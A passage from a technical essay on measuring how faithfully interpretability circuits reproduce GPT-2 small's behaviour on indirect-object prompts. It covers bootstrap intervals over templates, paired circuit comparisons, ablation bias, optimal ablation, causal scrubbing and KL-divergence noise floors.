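Variengien notes that the full model's logit difference has a standard deviation of around 30% of its mean. If the logit difference were normally distributed, it would be negative on only about 0.04% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that it was negative on 0.88% of their IOI prompts, about 20 times that share. Logit differences near zero, which produce the extreme percentages, are probably also more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

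One such prompt can distort the standard error as well as the average. If 999 prompts score 87% and one scores 20,000%, the average percentage has a standard error of 20 points.

Evan Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, but not for a complicated estimator or sampling scheme. A ratio of averages over grouped prompts is both. The bootstrap should therefore resample templates:

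1. Draw 15 templates with replacement from the original 15.
2. Include every prompt from each template drawn, in both name orders. If a template comes up twice, include its prompts twice.
3. Average the circuit's logit differences and the model's, then divide the first average by the second.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing single prompts instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. Even drawing whole templates gives an interval about 12% too narrow with 15 templates, because the method doesn't account for the error in estimating the spread between templates from so few. It also reuses the original replacement averages, so a researcher would have to draw new corrupted prompts as well to include the error in those averages.

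### Two circuits on the same prompts

Comparing two circuits takes less data than measuring either one precisely. A second IOI circuit might score 92%, also with a standard error of 4.4 points. If the two scores came from separate templates and prompts, the standard error of their difference would be 6.2 points, and a 5-point advantage would be weak evidence that the second circuit is more faithful.

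If both circuits face the same prompts, a hard template is likely to lower both scores, and this shared error cancels. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores across repeated samples. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, it falls to 2.0 points, and the 5-point advantage is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Even so, a test this precise would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were about 5.5 points or more.

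The ratio of averages makes pairing easy, because both circuits have the same denominator:

$$\text{score}_B-\text{score}_A = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(d_B-d_A)}{\operatorname{mean}(d_M)}$$

A researcher can use this difference directly in the template bootstrap. Both circuits should also receive the same replacement values. For example, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* pairs each test text with one other random text and keeps the same pairs in every experiment to make comparisons less noisy.

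Pairing matters there because the scores are percentages of a small change in the model's loss (its prediction error). Replacing the outputs of the induction heads raised the loss by 0.053, from 0.160 to 0.213, so an error of 0.005 in the loss would move a score by 9 points. Sharing the partners doesn't make any single score more accurate, since anything unusual about those texts affects them all.

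Few circuit studies report this kind of uncertainty. Rai and colleagues come closest. For each variant of a task, they drew two bootstrap samples from that variant's 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the absolute differences as the noise floor. If scores on single prompts had a standard deviation of 37 points, this floor would be about 7 points.

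They test the circuits from two variants on the same prompts, but they compute the noise floor from two independent samples. Pairing reduces the noise in the comparison but not in the floor, so the floor is probably too high for this purpose, and some of the pairs they counted as transferring may involve small but real losses.

### Averages that are too rough

Part of the shift comes from computing the replacement averages over small sets of corrupted prompts, which Miller and colleagues found lowers the IOI score.

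An average over $k$ prompts differs from the true average by a random error whose variance is proportional to $1/k$. Because a transformer is nonlinear, errors in opposite directions don't cancel in the average output as they would in a linear model. They leave a net shift, which for small errors is also roughly proportional to $1/k$. More templates would not remove this shift, because each template would still have its own inexact average.

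Researchers can therefore estimate the shift by doubling the set. This should halve the shift, so the original shift should be about twice the resulting rise in the score. If going from seven prompts per template to 14 raised the score from 87% to 89%, for example, a perfect average would give a score of about 91%, and the shift would account for about 4 of the 13 points.

### Optimal ablation

Even a perfect average may be a poor replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs, and only this kind of damage shows that the ablated part was doing something useful. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or gives it an inconsistent mixture of information that did not occur in training.

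To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace each component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the replacement still removes everything the output conveyed about it. Any extra damage from a different prompt-independent value must come from spoofing.

They measured the damage as KL divergence from the full model, ablating one attention head or MLP at a time in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts:

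| Standard ablation | Damage that remains with optimal ablation |
|---|---:|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Resample, from another IOI prompt | 17.7% |
| Mean, over IOI prompts | 33.0% |
| Mean, over prompts with random distinct names | 31.7% |
| Resample, from the same prompt with random distinct names | 88.9% |

*Values for the median component.*

In the fourth row, which is closest to the test that produced the 87%, about two thirds of the damage came from the replacement value and one third from the missing information. The last row shows how much a well-matched corrupted prompt helps, although such a prompt can keep useful information, such as the object and the place.

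The table's two-thirds figure for spoofing can't be applied to the 13-point shortfall, because the table describes single components and the IOI test ablates most of the attention heads at once. The table also uses KL divergence, which counts every change to the output as damage, whereas ablation can raise or lower the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the score rose to nearly 150%.

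Li and Janson also tested whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits for IOI had 62% less KL divergence under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% less than under resample ablation. They searched for circuits separately under each type of ablation, so these figures reflect different edges as well as different replacement values.

Li and Janson found that, under the other ablations, automatic searches produced circuits that were smaller than the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues and had 84% to 85% less divergence. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less divergence than the hand-built one. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the hand-built circuit contains most of the important parts and that spoofing had made it look worse. The remaining gap could still exist because the circuit lacks some important parts.

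### Random inputs in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, the test that Variengien applied to the IOI circuit, uses random replacement by design. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) starts with a hypothesis about which information each part of the model uses. The procedure picks a random test input and works backwards from the output. Where only one feature should matter under the hypothesis, it substitutes the activation from a random input that shares that feature, and where nothing should matter, it uses any random input. The score is an average over many runs.

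One experiment tested hypotheses about how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance. The test of the most detailed hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. That hypothesis recovered 72% of the model's performance, where 100% is the loss of the intact model and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. Less detailed hypotheses recovered 84% and 88%. The 72% score comes from 2,000 runs and has a standard error of just under 2 points, so sampling noise explains little of the 28-point shortfall.

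Random replacement can also bias the average score. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that adds two correlated terms. If each term has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their sum has a variance of 3. Drawing the terms from separate random inputs removes the correlation and reduces the variance of the sum to 2. If the extra variance was harming the model's predictions, the scrubbed model does better than it should, and the hypothesis looks more accurate than it is, even when the score is averaged over many runs.

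Redwood Research prefers random activations to fixed values because constants remove variation that the model may depend on. This objection also applies to optimal ablation, which uses the best constant. Li and Janson would count much of the damage from random activations as spoofing. The disagreement is partly about which claim to test. Random activations test whether it matters which input a component responds to, while optimal ablation tests how well the rest of the model could do without that component's information.

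Neither view gives a score at which an explanation is good enough. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing later wrote that they had thought they knew how to interpret its percentages, but were "actually pretty confused about this".

### Noise that does not cancel in KL divergence

Errors that cancel out in an average logit difference still raise an average KL divergence, whether they occur on different clean prompts or on a single clean prompt paired with different corrupted prompts.

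With $z_t$ for the circuit's logit for token $t$ and $P(t)$ for the full model's probability, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t P(t)\ln P(t) - \sum_t P(t)\,z_t + \ln\sum_t e^{z_t}$$

Errors in the logits that average to zero cancel in the second term because it is linear, but they raise the average of the last term because it curves upwards.

For example, suppose the full model prefers the correct name to the incorrect one by 3 logits, and the circuit prefers it by 5 with one corrupted prompt and by 1 with another. The divergences are 0.05 and 0.17, with an average of 0.11. Testing more corrupted prompts of the same kind would leave the average near 0.11. Averaging the circuit's logits before calculating the divergence would give zero.

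Li and Janson prove that, for any measure of loss, random replacement values that are independent of the prompt cannot give a lower average loss than the best constant. Each random value, if used for every prompt, would give an average loss at least as high as the best constant does, so the average over all the random values is at least as high too.

### A floor from a known circuit

A KL divergence above zero doesn't show that a circuit is incomplete. One way to judge the divergence is to run the same test on a circuit known to be correct. That circuit's divergence is the noise floor for the model and set of corrupted prompts used.

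The hard-coded Tracr models are a poor guide to this noise because their circuits reproduce the output exactly, which puts the noise floor at zero. Trained or partly synthetic models with a trusted reference circuit are more realistic. In their discovery experiments, Geng and colleagues report that reference circuits scored 98.8% to 99.7% on new prompts under resample ablation. Most of these scores measure agreement with the full model's answers. By that measure, a shortfall of about 1 point is not evidence that a circuit is missing a part. Some automatically discovered circuits reached 100% on the same tasks, so the reference score is not an upper limit.

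A floor from one model may not suit another, since GPT-2 small could be more or less sensitive to odd replacement values. Researchers can instead separate the two kinds of error within GPT-2 by testing each clean prompt with several corrupted ones. If $d_C$ varies with the corrupted prompt and $d_M$ is the full model's logit difference, then

$$\operatorname{mean}\big[(d_C-d_M)^2\big] = \big(\operatorname{mean}(d_C)-d_M\big)^2 + \operatorname{var}(d_C)$$

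where the means and the variance are over corrupted prompts. The first term on the right is an error that persists whatever the replacement. The second is the effect of changing the replacement. In the example with 5 and 1 logits, the average squared error is 4, and all of it comes from the second term. A circuit that always gave 1 logit would also have an average squared error of 4, but all of it would persist.

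With only a few corrupted prompts, the first term is too high because some noise remains in the average. The amount to subtract is the estimated variance divided by the number of corrupted prompts. This correction would be tiny in the crossed design of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which has 1,000 corrupted prompts for every clean one.

### The part left for missing edges

Together, the illustrative figures show that the 87% score is weak evidence about how much the circuit omits. If rough replacement averages account for 4 of the 13 points, 9 remain. With much larger averaging sets but the same 15 templates, the 95% interval for those 9 points would run from about 1 to 17. With 60 templates, it would run from about 5 to 13, which is narrow enough to rule out a perfect match under that type of ablation.

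This interval would still apply only to mean ablation of nodes. The circuit's excess under edge ablation is also a mismatch with the full model, but it suggests that the circuit is missing a different kind of part, one that reduces the model's preference.

To show that particular edges are missing from the circuit, researchers can add them and repeat the comparison on the same new prompts. If the edges were really missing, the paired improvement should be larger than its standard error, hold on templates that weren't used to choose the edges, and persist when the replacement values change. Adding the same number of random edges provides a control. Zhang and colleagues ran much of this test when they restored heads to the IOI circuit and found that it began to reproduce the model's errors. However, they measured agreement on answers, so we can't tell from their result how many of the 13 points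 those heads would recover.
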